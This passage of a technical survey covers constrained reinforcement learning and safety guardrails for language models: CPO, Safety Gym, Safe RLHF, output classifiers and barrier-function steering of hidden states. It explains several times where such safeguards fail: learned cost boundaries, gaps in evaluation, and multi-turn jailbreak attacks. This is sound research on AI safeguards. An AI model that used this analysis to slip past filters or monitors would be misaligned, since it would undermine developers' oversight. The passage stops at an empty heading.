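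Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots: a point that can move and turn, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In one task, a robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a region narrower than the circle. In the other, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit for most of training. The method that adjusts a penalty on cost usually met the limit by the end, but often overshot or undershot it earlier in training. When the ant learned to run, for example, its cost rose faster than the method could raise the penalty.

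They also tried fixed penalties for each unit of cost. With a penalty of 1, the ant ran in circles and accumulated enormous costs. With a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. This is good evidence for setting a limit on cost instead of a fixed penalty, since a designer would have had little chance of guessing the right penalty in advance.

### Safety Gym and the cost of learning

The results looked different two years later in Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated environments with constraints. In each, one of three robots has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box among hazards. The layout changes at random in every run, so the robot cannot memorise a safe path. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe, such as touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise.

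Ray and colleagues set the limit at an expected cost of 25 for each run of 1,000 steps. They recorded the reward and cost per run, and also the average cost per step over the whole of training, since harm done while learning counts too. They compared CPO with two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, each with and without an adjustable price on harm. The table shows averages over the 18 environments at the end of training, scaled so that PPO without constraints scores 1:

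| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost per step over all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a price | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a price | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO exceeded the limit in almost every environment, while the simpler Lagrangian methods came close to meeting it. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and conclude that the new environments are harder than the earlier ones. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) also notes that such errors force CPO to take extra steps to recover from violations, which is often difficult and may not always work well. The comparison is weakened because Ray and colleagues left out a component of the original CPO that predicts failures, tuned the algorithms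 by hand, and ran each one only three times per environment. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on CPO's update.

Meeting the cost limit reduced the Lagrangian methods' reward by two thirds or more. On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no reward, although the same robot learned to walk well when trained without constraints.

Even a learner that always kept to the limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 could have taken 250,000 unsafe steps over the 10 million training steps of the simpler robots. Ray and colleagues point out that learners of this type, which have no model of the environment and don't store past experience, have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues prevented such events from the first trial, but only because somebody had supplied such a model.

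Ray and colleagues also answer a more basic objection, that constraints only move the difficulty from writing a good reward function to writing a good cost function. They reply that algorithms can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards. A cost function may also carry over between tasks, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. Their reply is reasonable, but they concede the main point, that the constraint is only as good as the cost function. OpenAI listed combining constrained learning with human preferences among its open problems.

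### Safe RLHF: one prompt, one answer

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied that combination to language models. Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A single score mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, which often conflict. For example, refusing to explain how to commit a murder is harmless but unhelpful.

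Dai and colleagues measured helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers once for each quality. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model *R*(*y*, *x*) and a cost model *C*(*y*, *x*), where *x* is the prompt and *y* the answer. The cost is positive for answers that the cost model classifies as harmful and negative for those it classifies as harmless.

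The constraint they wanted was

$$C(y,x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every answer } y .$$

This is the output-level definition from the first section, where the permitted set *S*(*x*) contains the answers with a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, Dai and colleagues replaced it with a limit on the average:

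$$E\big[C(y,x)\big] + d \le 0 ,$$

where *d* is now a safety margin. They then trained the model with an adjustable price on harm.

Dai and colleagues define their problem as a constrained MDP, citing Altman, and describe their method as the first to integrate safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) identifies their training algorithm as PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and cites the Safety Gym paper for it. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset of human judgements on harm, used the same algorithm with a learned cost model.

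Safe RLHF loses much of the original problem's sequential structure. In Safety Gym, a trajectory has 1,000 steps, and each action changes the robot's situation. In Safe RLHF, a trajectory is one prompt followed by one answer. The model produces the answer word by word, but the cost model scores the finished text, so the whole answer is in effect one action. The process then ends, with no next state in which a reader acts on the answer or asks a follow-up question. Dai and colleagues name the restriction to single exchanges as a limitation.

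A limit on average cost is also a weaker constraint in Safe RLHF than in Safety Gym, where a harmless step has a cost of 0 and cannot offset a harmful one. Safe RLHF gives harmless answers negative costs. Nine answers that score −1 offset one that scores +9, so even a limit of zero does not rule out harmful answers. The average is taken over the training prompts, so a harmful answer to a rare kind of prompt hardly affects it.

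As a training method, it worked well for its time. Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave answers annotators judged harmful to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts. After three rounds of training, the figure was 2.45%, and annotators also rated the new model much more helpful. For the second and third rounds, researchers wrote attacks on the current model and added the successful ones to the training prompts, so the improvement does not come from the constraint alone.

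To isolate the effect of adjusting the penalty weight, Dai and colleagues separately tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight. This matches what Achiam and colleagues found with the ant.

### Successors and "almost sure" safety

Several later methods keep the two learned scores but change the constraint or the training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the adjustable penalty weight to models that also take images as input, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proposes a method that leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text. It also describes three other methods. HC-RLHF replaces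 the limit on expected cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of only its mean, and SafeDPO solves the constrained problem by supervised learning, without a reinforcement-learning stage.

Ji and colleagues also work at that stage, and they make the strongest claim for their method, InferenceGuard. They treat text generation as a constrained MDP in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action adds one token (a word or part of one). Each new token is added to the end of the text, so the dynamics are known exactly. They add the remaining budget to the state, as described above, and assign an infinite penalty to any text that uses it up. They prove that any optimal policy for this problem with a finite expected penalty gives answers that stay within the budget almost surely (with probability one).

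The proof is correct about the budget, but "safe" here means only that a cost function assigns the text a low enough total. In the experiments, that function is a learned model from Dai and colleagues, and the budget is 10. If the model gives a harmful answer a low enough score, the answer counts as safe. The theorem also assumes that an answer within the budget can be found for every prompt and that the policy is exactly optimal.

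InferenceGuard only approximates that policy. It generates several possible continuations at a time, uses a small trained network to predict which will stay within the budget, and continues from the best ones. On test prompts from a public safety dataset, 91.04% of its answers stayed within the budget when the underlying model was Alpaca-7B, and 100% did when it was Beaver-7B-v3, which had already gone through Safe RLHF. So for the model without safety training, about one answer in eleven exceeded the limit that an optimal policy would almost surely stay within under the theorem. The cost model also scored the answers, so even the 100% is not an independent measure of harm.

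The experiments show the difference between the two kinds of constraint. Ji and colleagues gave the rival methods a penalty for harm. Some of these methods achieved a reasonable average cost, but all of them produced answers that went over the budget. The penalty also made them too cautious on prompts where the answers were already safe, which lowered their reward. Tracking the budget for each answer largely avoids both problems. Ji and colleagues did not study jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, and they leave open whether their guarantee would hold against them.

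## Judging language models output by output

Safe RLHF starts from a constrained MDP but ends up scoring one answer at a time. Most safeguards around deployed language models apply a similar test to each prompt or answer, but many seem to have come from content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a website should remove. A safeguard's origin matters because only the methods built on control theory come with a theorem whose assumptions one can check.

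### Borrowed mathematics and separate origins

Some recent methods borrow explicitly from control theory. *BarrierSteer* (2026) starts with classifiers that detect unsafe content from a model's hidden states, the numbers the network computes internally as it produces text. It treats these classifiers as control barrier functions and steers the hidden states away from the region they mark as unsafe, without changing the model's parameters.

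Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, point out that such a filter counts text as safe even when it is arbitrarily close to the toxicity threshold. Their filter enforces a fixed clearance from the threshold. They prove that a trajectory that starts with enough clearance keeps it, provided the network and the classifier meet conditions that ensure a permitted correction always exists. As the required clearance shrinks to zero, the permitted trajectories satisfy a second-order exponential barrier condition like the one control theorists use for cars. So far, the evidence that the filter works in practice comes from simulations on a small network.

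Both methods use mathematics from control theory, but a classifier learns the safety boundary. The theorems apply to that learned boundary, and *BarrierSteer* makes its guarantees conditional on the boundary capturing the intended property. Safe RLHF depends on its learned cost model in the same way.

The classifiers in wide use look more like moderation tools. OpenAI's Moderation API (2022) and Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) sort prompts and answers into categories such as self-harm, hate speech and sexual content, and block or flag violations. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) has language models label conversations, with instructions that begin "You are a content moderation expert."

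Other methods came from research on toxic language. DExperts, for example, shifts a model's word choices towards those of an "expert" model and away from those of a toxic "anti-expert". Refusal training grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, so it shares some tools with constrained decision processes. Developers often limit how far training may move a model from its starting point, using the same Kullback-Leibler divergence as CPO. That limit keeps the model's general behaviour from drifting but does not limit harm.

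Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, write that research on guardrails has largely developed in isolation from robotics and has often rediscovered old ideas. The evidence for this is thin. They are roboticists who want the field to adopt their tools, and they surveyed methods rather than studying who cited or learned from whom. A researcher may also know about invariant sets without mentioning them. Ramnauth and colleagues call moderation classifiers coarse approximations of safe sets, but this is an interpretation and doesn't show where the classifiers came from. Influence from control theory is documented for a small group of methods, but there is no comparable evidence for the common classifiers.

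### What a classifier takes in and returns

An input classifier reads the user's prompt before the model answers. An output classifier reads the answer, usually together with the prompt or the whole conversation. Either one returns a category or a score, and the system blocks the text if the score reaches some threshold *t*. If the output classifier gives answer *y* to prompt *x* the score *p*(*x*, *y*), it permits the set

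$$\hat S(x) = \{\, y : p(x,y) < t \,\}.$$

The hat marks this as an estimate of *S*(*x*), the set of answers the designer meant to permit. Lowering *t* blocks more harmful answers and also more harmless ones.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a safeguard with separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, and compares two ways to get a verdict from a language model. In the first, a prompt states the task and the possible classes, and the model's next-token prediction is the verdict. The second adds a "value head", a new component that turns the model's internal numbers into a score. Next-token prediction worked better for both classifiers, especially the input classifier, and the researchers adopted it for that one. They suspect that it makes better use of what the model has already learned about language, whereas a value head adds parameters that need training.

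Somebody also has to decide where the boundary lies. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available classifier for prompts, criticises the usual lists of categories because each category contains both harmful and legitimate requests. "Violence", for example, covers planning an attack and studying a war. HaloGuard's developers therefore write a "constitution" that describes what to block and what to let through, such as journalism, victim support and legal discussion. They fix this text before generating training examples from it. The constitution specifies *S*(*x*) more carefully than a list of topics, but the trained classifier can still get the boundary wrong.

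### From labels to a rate

Benchmarks such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench turn these verdicts into a number. A tester sends the model *N* prompts, many of them designed to get round its safety training, and a judge labels each answer. The result is the share of answers that the judge considers unacceptable:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf 1\big[\,y_i \notin \hat S(x_i)\,\big].$$

The rate depends on the choice of prompts as much as on the model. Harmful conversations are rare in ordinary use, so the study *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* over-samples them. For each category of harm, it uses 200 conversations flagged by an automatic system and 1,000 unflagged ones. The judge reads a written definition and the full conversation, checks each criterion, and compares the conversation with positive and negative examples.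 The researchers then weight the results by how common the category is (0.88% for harassment) to estimate rates for real traffic.

Suppose the judge finds harassment in 150 of the 200 flagged conversations and in 10 of the 1,000 others. In the sample, that is 160 out of 1,200, or 13%. If the automatic system flags 0.88% of real traffic, the estimated rate there is

$$0.0088\cdot 0.75 + 0.9912\cdot 0.01 \approx 1.7\% .$$

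About 60% of this estimate comes from conversations the automatic system did not flag. These may be real cases the system missed, but a judge that mislabels 1% of harmless conversations would produce the same figure.

A measured rate also can't prove that a model meets the output-level definition, which covers every prompt. If 1,000 randomly drawn prompts produce no unacceptable answers, the true rate of unacceptable answers for such prompts could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). Attackers don't draw prompts at random, and Ramnauth and colleagues note that even strong defences fail against some jailbreaks.

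### When output checks give invariance

Under certain conditions, checking each output does give forward invariance. Take the state $s_t$ to be the transcript up to and including the user's latest message. The model adds an answer $y_t$, the user adds a message $x_{t+1}$, and the new state is the longer transcript:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t\, y_t\, x_{t+1} .$$

Ji and colleagues use the same idea token by token, whereas one step here is a whole answer. The user's message is a disturbance, because the model doesn't choose it. Let the constraint set *K* contain the transcripts in which every answer was acceptable when the model gave it, so $y_i \in S(s_i)$ for every earlier answer. The whole transcript now replaces the prompt in the output-level definition.

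Suppose a filter lets an answer through only if it belongs to $S(s_t)$. If $s_t$ is in *K*, then $s_{t+1}$ is in *K* too. The user's next message can't change this, however offensive it is, because *K* restricts only the model's answers. In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, the user's messages are uncontrollable events, and none of them leads out of the accepted set. The user's opening message is in *K* because the model hasn't answered yet, so by induction the transcript stays in *K* forever and *K* is forward invariant.

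The filter doesn't need to look ahead because *K* contains no states from which failure is unavoidable. As long as every transcript in *K* has an acceptable next answer, the constraint set and the safe set are the same, as they are for a vehicle without momentum.

Staying in *K* amounts to safety only if harm depends on the transcript alone. If a shop owner and a burglar ask how to disable the same alarm, in the same words, and receive the same answer, their transcripts are identical, so *K* contains both or neither. The proof still holds for *K*, but if *K* contains them, staying in *K* no longer means that nobody comes to harm. Accepting only transcripts that would be harmless from any user avoids this problem, but then the shop owner gets no help.

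The check must also never pass an unacceptable answer. If it rejects an acceptable one by mistake, the transcript stays in *K* as long as the filter can substitute something acceptable. But once an unacceptable answer is delivered, the transcript leaves *K* permanently, because no later answer can undo it. If the chance of this is at most 0.1% at each turn, a 50-turn conversation has up to a 5% chance of leaving *K*.

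Finally, every transcript in *K* must have an acceptable next answer, and the filter must be able to find it. Developers usually rely on a refusal for this. But suppose an assistant agrees to guide somebody through an emergency until help arrives, and ten minutes later the person asks for a medical instruction that the assistant's rules forbid. If breaking off would also be unacceptable, the transcript has no acceptable next answer, even though agreeing to help looked harmless. *K* is then not controlled invariant, and the designer would have to work backwards by elimination, as with the rowing boat, to find which earlier answers to block.

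### Reasons to judge outputs anyway

Output-level definitions are easy to test, because two laboratories can send the same prompts to a model and compare the labels. They also take little work to apply, since a classifier can label text without predicting what the user will do. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that developers can easily update such classifiers and add them to existing systems, which makes them attractive for large-scale use.

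A rule about outputs also doesn't depend on who the user is, which helps because a developer that serves millions of strangers usually can't verify that somebody is a nurse or a journalist. HaloGuard's exceptions for legitimate contexts weaken this advantage a little, because anybody can claim to be writing an article. The developer can also control what its system outputs, but it has little influence over what a reader does with an answer and often never finds out.

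These are good reasons when the text itself is dangerous in anybody's hands, as a working recipe for a nerve agent would be, because knowing the rest of the conversation would add little. They are weaker when the harm comes from how a long conversation develops.

### Guardrails over whole interactions

Ramnauth and colleagues focus on uses such as therapy, care and education, where harm can build gradually. A tutor may become discouraging through a series of blunt corrections, or a support system may drift into advice it isn't qualified to give, although no single message would fail a moderation check. In their example, a user tells a mental-health agent that nobody would care if they disappeared, and the agent suggests getting some rest and revisiting things tomorrow. The reply is polite and contains no harmful content, but a check that simulated likely responses might find that it often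 leads to the user announcing a decision to act, and would then reject it.

Ramnauth and colleagues use the formal model from control theory. The permitted actions, $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, are those that keep the next state in a set $S_{\text{safe}}$ whatever the user does. They define $S_{\text{safe}}$ as the states that are acceptable under some specification, which makes it a constraint set in the terms used here. Choosing from $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ at each step may therefore fail in the same way as checking only that the car has not yet hit the wall, because the system can reach an acceptable state in which $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is empty. In that case, they have the system regenerate or defer its answer. One extension they propose is to look several turns ahead, which could keep the system out of such states.

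They also argue that classifiers only detect violations, whereas a guarantee requires preventing them, and that moderation acts after the model has produced its answer. This objection holds for a classifier that flags a message after the user has read it, but not for one that blocks an answer before delivery, as a post-posed shield does with an action.

The design they propose, the Grounded Observer, works the same way. A base model proposes a response, and a second component, the observer, measures features of the response and of the conversation so far. Each rule, or "overlay", sets a limit on these features and a tolerance for missing it. For example, an overlay might require an empathy score of at least 0.50 whenever the user seems frustrated. A response that scores 0.47 misses the limit by 0.03, so it passes with a tolerance of 0.05 but fails with a tolerance of 0.01. A response that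 scores 0.21 fails with either. If the deviation is small, the observer can let the response through and send the base model a correction for next time. If it is large, the observer has the base model generate a new response or switches to a prepared fallback.

Many of the failures that Ramnauth and colleagues describe, such as a run of discouraging remarks, are visible in the transcript. A classifier that reads the full conversation, as some already do, could therefore detect them. The more basic difficulties are predicting where an acceptable answer will lead and accounting for facts that never appear in the text.

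### The three deployments

Ramnauth and colleagues have used observers in three settings, which they present as demonstrations that such a system can be built, not as controlled comparisons with other methods. They claim no absolute formal guarantee, because the observer evaluates responses using selected features and an approximate state. If these misrepresent the situation, or if a rule is incomplete, enforcement can fail without warning.

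In the first setting, described in *More than Chit-Chat* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2024), three volunteers held 150 conversations with ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and LLaMA-2, each instructed to make casual small talk. Raters scored every response on five-point scales. The models averaged 4.55 for wordiness and the volunteers 1.23. With each further response in a conversation, the models' scores for wordiness and specificity also rose by about 0.1 points, and their scores for coherence fell by about 0.1. This is direct evidence of drift, though from models that are now several generations old. Ramnauth and colleagues argue that more capable models will need more supervision because they can do more, but the deployments don't test this claim.

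The researchers then added an observer to GPT-3.5 and had the volunteers hold 50 more conversations. Of 250 responses, the observer let 106 through with a correction to apply next time and forced a rewrite of 14. The responses were closer to the volunteers' own in length, tone, specificity and coherence. In a later test, 100 people watched five pairs of videos of a robot in conversation and rated the version with the observer 1.0 to 1.8 points higher on ten-point scales. The observer clearly improved the conversations on average, but the paper doesn't report whether the drift within a conversation stopped, which matters most for the argument about trajectories. To avoid delays, the observer also forced rewrites sparingly and partly at random, so even a large deviation could get through.

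The second deployment put a robot in the homes of 25 autistic adults for about a week to help them practise small talk. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2025) recorded 2,114 conversations in *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD*. The observer sent back 65% of the model's first proposals, mostly for being too long. It asked for a second rewrite of 21% of responses and a third of 1%, and it could ask for no more than three so that the robot would answer in time. The falling percentages suggest that the feedback worked within each turn. Over the study, however, the robot's turns still became significantly longer.

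Between the first session and the last, the share of conversations that participants started rose from 34% to 64%, and the share of turns in which they made eye contact rose from 24% to 51%. The study had no control group, and the researchers avoid strong claims about the training's effectiveness because the participants may have just grown used to the robot. These figures do not measure the guardrail's reliability.

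Some of the home system's rules governed whether the robot spoke at all. A camera counted the people in the room, and a sound classifier distinguished live conversation from television. If two or more people seemed to be talking, the robot skipped the session. Checking only the robot's words could not have enforced this rule, because the same greeting is fine when the user is alone but intrusive during a family conversation.

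The third system, RESET, ran for a month in a public school, in a room where distressed children go to calm down. The robot could offer small talk, breathing exercises, exploration activities, drawing and storytelling. An observer for each activity controlled what the robot said and when, while a higher-level observer decided whether to start, stop or switch activities. The aim was to get children back to class sooner, so a long conversation was not a sign of success. Ramnauth and colleagues report lessons from the design in this paper and leave the results to a separate one.

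In their account, an open question can engage a calm child but further upset an overwhelmed one, who may do better with a short sentence or silence. Sometimes the robot had to interrupt a child who was stuck on one subject, although most dialogue systems treat interruptions as errors. A suitable reply could also make matters worse if it came too late. The set of acceptable responses therefore changed with the child's condition, sometimes abruptly. The robot had to infer that condition from signs such as silence, repeated refusals and rapid changes of subject. An observer that mistakes an overwhelmed child for a calm one will allow an open question that could upset the child further.

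## What counts as the state of a language model or agent

In the school robot example, the state clearly included the child's condition, though the robot had to infer it. It is less clear what counts as the state of a language model. It could be the text so far, the numbers inside the network, or facts about the files and accounts that an agent can change. The right choice depends on which system the engineer is trying to control.

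### Model as plant or model as controller

Control engineers call the system under control the **plant**. In the braking example, the car is the plant and whatever works the brakes is the controller. A language model can be either. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey by control theorists, treats alignment as a control problem in which the neural network is the plant. The controller is an added filter that changes the model's next word or its internal numbers. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in networked and physical control systems, describes systems in which the model is the controller. The model issues commands, and a barrier-function filter overrides or adjusts them before a machine carries them out.

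Suppose a company asks an assistant to tidy its files. If the model is the plant, failure means producing a certain kind of text, so the state has to determine what text can come next. If the model is the controller, failure means losing a file, so the state has to determine what a command will do to the files. A state that predicts the text perfectly can fail to predict what happens to the files, because the words "delete the old reports" are the same whether or not a backup exists.

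The three candidates have different gaps:

| Candidate state | Can a filter read it exactly? | Dynamics | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text so far | yes | add the next token | a classifier has to supply it |
| Activations | yes, for whoever runs the model | the network's own computation, usually simplified | a learned boundary |
| Facts about the environment | only if the system records them | estimated from logs | an engineer declares which facts count as harm |

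### The text so far

A model with fixed weights computes the probabilities of the next token only from the text so far, so the text meets the definition of a state. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) uses the text as the state in an early barrier-function filter for language models. As in the method of Ji and colleagues, adding a token *t* to the text *s* gives the next state, *st*, so the dynamics are known exactly.

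Harm is another matter. Miyaoka and Inoue need a function *h* that is non-negative for desirable text and negative for the rest, and they build it from an existing classifier. In their experiments "desirable" means cheerful. The classifier gives each text a positive, a neutral and a negative score, and *h* is the positive score minus the larger of the other two. The filter then applies the barrier condition for systems that move in steps, and permits a token only if

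$$h(st) \ge q\,h(s), \qquad 0 \le q \le 1 .$$

With *q* = 0, the text only has to stay desirable. With *q* = 1, no token may lower the score at all.

Suppose the text so far scores 0.5 and *q* = 0.4, so the next text must score at least 0.2. The model gives "but" a probability of 50%, "and" 30% and "because" 20%, and the resulting texts would score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.45. The filter removes "but" and rescales the other two to 60% and 40%. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* that this is the smallest change to the probabilities, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, that satisfies the condition.

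They tested the filter on Llama 3 8B with the first five tokens of 50 Reddit posts, chosen because the unfiltered model continued them in a way the classifier did not count as positive. GPT-5-mini rated how positive the results were from 0 to 1. The average was 0.24 without the filter, 0.35 to 0.39 with *q* between 0 and 0.8, and 0.66 with *q* = 1. At the strictest setting, the filter rejected about 10,500 tokens for each text of at most 30 new tokens, and one text ended in hashtags such as "#lovely #fun".

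The filter keeps *h* non-negative by construction, so the classifier counted the filtered texts as positive throughout. GPT-5-mini still rated them below 0.4 on average at every setting except the strictest. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the low ratings suggest that the classifier and GPT-5-mini judge positivity differently.

Part of the problem may be that the classifier was trained on complete texts but has to score fragments such as "It is a". An acceptable sentence can also start with a fragment that looks bad. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which the filter would probably stop at the third or fourth word. A later version of their filter checks several tokens at a time, so it can let such sentences through, but it takes longer because the model has to generate more candidates.

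In the 2024 paper, Miyaoka and Inoue compare *h* to the distance between a car and an obstacle. For a car with momentum, distance alone is not a valid barrier function, because it doesn't include the stopping distance. This matters for text only if text has something like momentum. In one sense it has none, since a writer can reverse the meaning of almost any sentence with a "not" or abandon it. So a permitted token probably exists most of the time, although Miyaoka and Inoue don't prove it. Their program checks likely tokens in turn until enough of them pass.

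In another sense, text does have momentum, because a model that has begun to explain how to pick a lock will probably continue. A filter that scores only the text so far detects the explanation only once it appears. *RBCBF*, a method from 2026, treats a violation as the build-up of risk along the text and can roll the text back to an earlier point before correcting it. This is possible for text, though not for a moving car, because a system can delete words that nobody has read yet.

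The text also omits anything the conversation doesn't mention, such as whether the person asking about an alarm is the shop owner or a burglar. This doesn't matter for predicting what the model will write, but it matters a great deal for an agent with access to files.

### Moving a hidden state across a learned boundary

Whoever runs a model can also read its hidden states, or activations, which each layer of the network computes for each token. The numbers for the latest token depend on all the text before it. A small classifier can therefore use these numbers to label the text, which takes less computation than running a second language model.

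*BarrierSteer* trains such a classifier on answers that people or other classifiers have labelled safe or unsafe. The hidden state of every token gets the label of the whole answer. If an unsafe answer opens with "Sure, here is", the hidden states of those harmless words are labelled unsafe too. This makes the labels noisy, but it may also teach the classifier to predict whether an answer will become unsafe.

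Let *z*ₜ be the hidden state at token *t*, and let *h* now be the learned function, non-negative on the side that the classifier counts as safe. The model has just moved from *z*ₜ₋₁ to *z*ₜ. If *z*ₜ is on the wrong side, the filter looks for the most similar step *u* that meets the barrier condition:

$$\min_u \;\|u-(z_t-z_{t-1})\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(z_t)\cdot u \ge -\alpha\,h(z_t).$$

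It then replaces *z*ₜ by *z*ₜ₋₁ + *u*, and the model goes on from there.

In a simple example, the hidden state has two numbers and the boundary is where the first number is zero, so *h* is the first number. The model moves from (1, 0) to (−0.5, 2), a step of (−1.5, 2). With α = 1, the first part of the step must be at least 0.5, so the filter changes the step to (0.5, 2) and the hidden state to (1.5, 2). The second number keeps its value because the boundary doesn't depend on it. A larger α pushes the state further back, because here the filter acts once *h* is negative. For the car, *h* was positive, so a larger α made the filter act later.

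The quadratic program has a closed-form solution with one or two boundaries. When there are more, *BarrierSteer* merges them into one smooth function. Its steering step is 58 to 79 times faster than that of SaP, an earlier method that uses straight boundaries and must search for each correction. In tests on four model families and ten kinds of attack, *BarrierSteer* substantially reduced the share of attacks that succeeded.

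This filter is designed as if it could set the hidden state directly. That is accurate for a single step, because software can overwrite the numbers. But the filter's condition doesn't predict the next hidden state, which the network will compute from the next token and everything before it. The filter can correct that state too once it is computed, but it can't predict that a series of corrections will be necessary.

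### Forecasting where an answer is heading

In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) try to supply the forecast. They begin with an exact state, the key-value cache, where the model stores intermediate results for every earlier token. The cache grows with each token, so they replace it with the latest token's activations at layer 20. They also assume the model always picks the most likely token, which removes the randomness.

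The replacement is convenient, but it may not be a state in the sense used here, because the model's next step depends on the whole cache. Two conversations with similar numbers at layer 20 could continue differently. Karnik and Bansal call their version partially observable.

They then borrow the value function from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The margin ℓ is 0.5 minus the probability, according to a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets, that the text so far is offensive. The value is the smallest margin on the rest of the path:

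$$V(z_t) = \min_{\tau \ge t} \ell(z_\tau).$$

In the earlier definition of *V*, the controller acted to keep the margin as large as possible. Here, *V* only predicts what the model will do if left alone. A negative value therefore doesn't mean that failure is unavoidable, and intervening may still prevent it. When *V* falls below a threshold, the filter tries small random changes to the hidden state and keeps the one with the highest predicted value.

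A neural network learns *V* from recorded answers. On Llama2-7b, it flagged 98.5% of the offensive answers but also 25% of the inoffensive ones. Across the models tested, the flags came seven to ten tokens ahead on average. About 14% of Llama2-7b's answers to one set of test prompts were offensive. At that rate, roughly six in ten flags would be false alarms, which is tolerable if a flag leads to a small nudge but much less so if it ends the conversation.

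Karnik and Bansal tested the steering on prompts that had led to offensive answers. It made between 54% (Falcon-7B) and 85% (Qwen2-1.5B) of the answers inoffensive, compared with 12% to 48% for two earlier methods. The classifier that defined failure also scored the results, so the comparison measures how well each method satisfies that classifier. The steered answers fitted their prompts less well than those of the earlier methods. When one prompt began to ask how somebody would feel, the unsteered model continued with a description of sexual violence, while the steered model asked how it would feel to be in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm".

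*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) extends the idea to whole conversations, in which an attacker leads the model from harmless questions to harmful ones in small steps. The state is a learned summary of the dialogue that changes with each turn. A neural barrier function takes the current state and the user's new message, and the system filters out the message if the function's value is negative. The plant is the whole conversation, and the filter restricts the user's input to it. Both the state and its dynamics are learned, so invariance in the mathematical model carries over to real conversations only as far as that model matches them.

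### Steering through the first token

Other work uses less realistic networks so that it can prove exact theorems. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* models the tokens as points that move continuously and lets the filter act only on the first token. It proves that, in this setting, any function meeting mild assumptions is a control barrier function. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* says the result covers a toxicity classifier for almost every choice of the model's weights.

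That is a strong theorem about control, but it establishes very little about toxicity. A classifier that measured the wrong thing would also satisfy its assumptions if it were smooth enough, and the filter would then keep the model on one side of a boundary that had nothing to do with harm.

Singh and colleagues build their clearance filter on this model. Time in the model is the depth of the network, so a trajectory follows the tokens through the layers. The model leaves out how a real system samples a word and then runs the network again on the longer text. The filter moves the first token, while the classifier scores the last one. The first token affects the score only through the score's rate of change, just as the brakes affect a car's distance only through its speed.

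The certificate holds only while the tokens stay in a region where the first token can influence the last and where the classifier's score changes with position. Near a maximum or minimum of the score, the required correction can grow without limit, and the proof assumes that the filter can make corrections of any size. The guarantee doesn't cover a prompt that starts too close to the boundary or moves towards it too fast. Somebody would also have to check these conditions for each model.

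The simulation has two tokens on a circle, and "toxicity" is how far the second token points away from a chosen direction. In 150 runs, the clearance filter's median closest distance to the toxicity threshold was 0.340, against 0.080 for the older barrier filter, but it used more than fifty times as much control effort. No run crossed the threshold, though 1.3% of those with the clearance filter came closer than the 0.1 it was supposed to guarantee. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because the proof assumes continuous corrections, while the simulation made them in steps. The same mismatch made the car's filter fail when it updated only once a second. When an adversary disturbed the corrections, 18% of runs with the clearance filter crossed the threshold, compared with 55% with the older filter.

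Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to the mathematical model and the score, not to a deployed language model. They also show how to carry a guarantee from one classifier to another. If the filter uses a smooth copy whose score differs from the original's by at most 0.03, a clearance of 0.1 on the copy guarantees at least 0.07 on the original. There is no comparable bound on the gap between the original classifier's score and actual harm, either for this method or for any activation method above.

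### Facts about the environment

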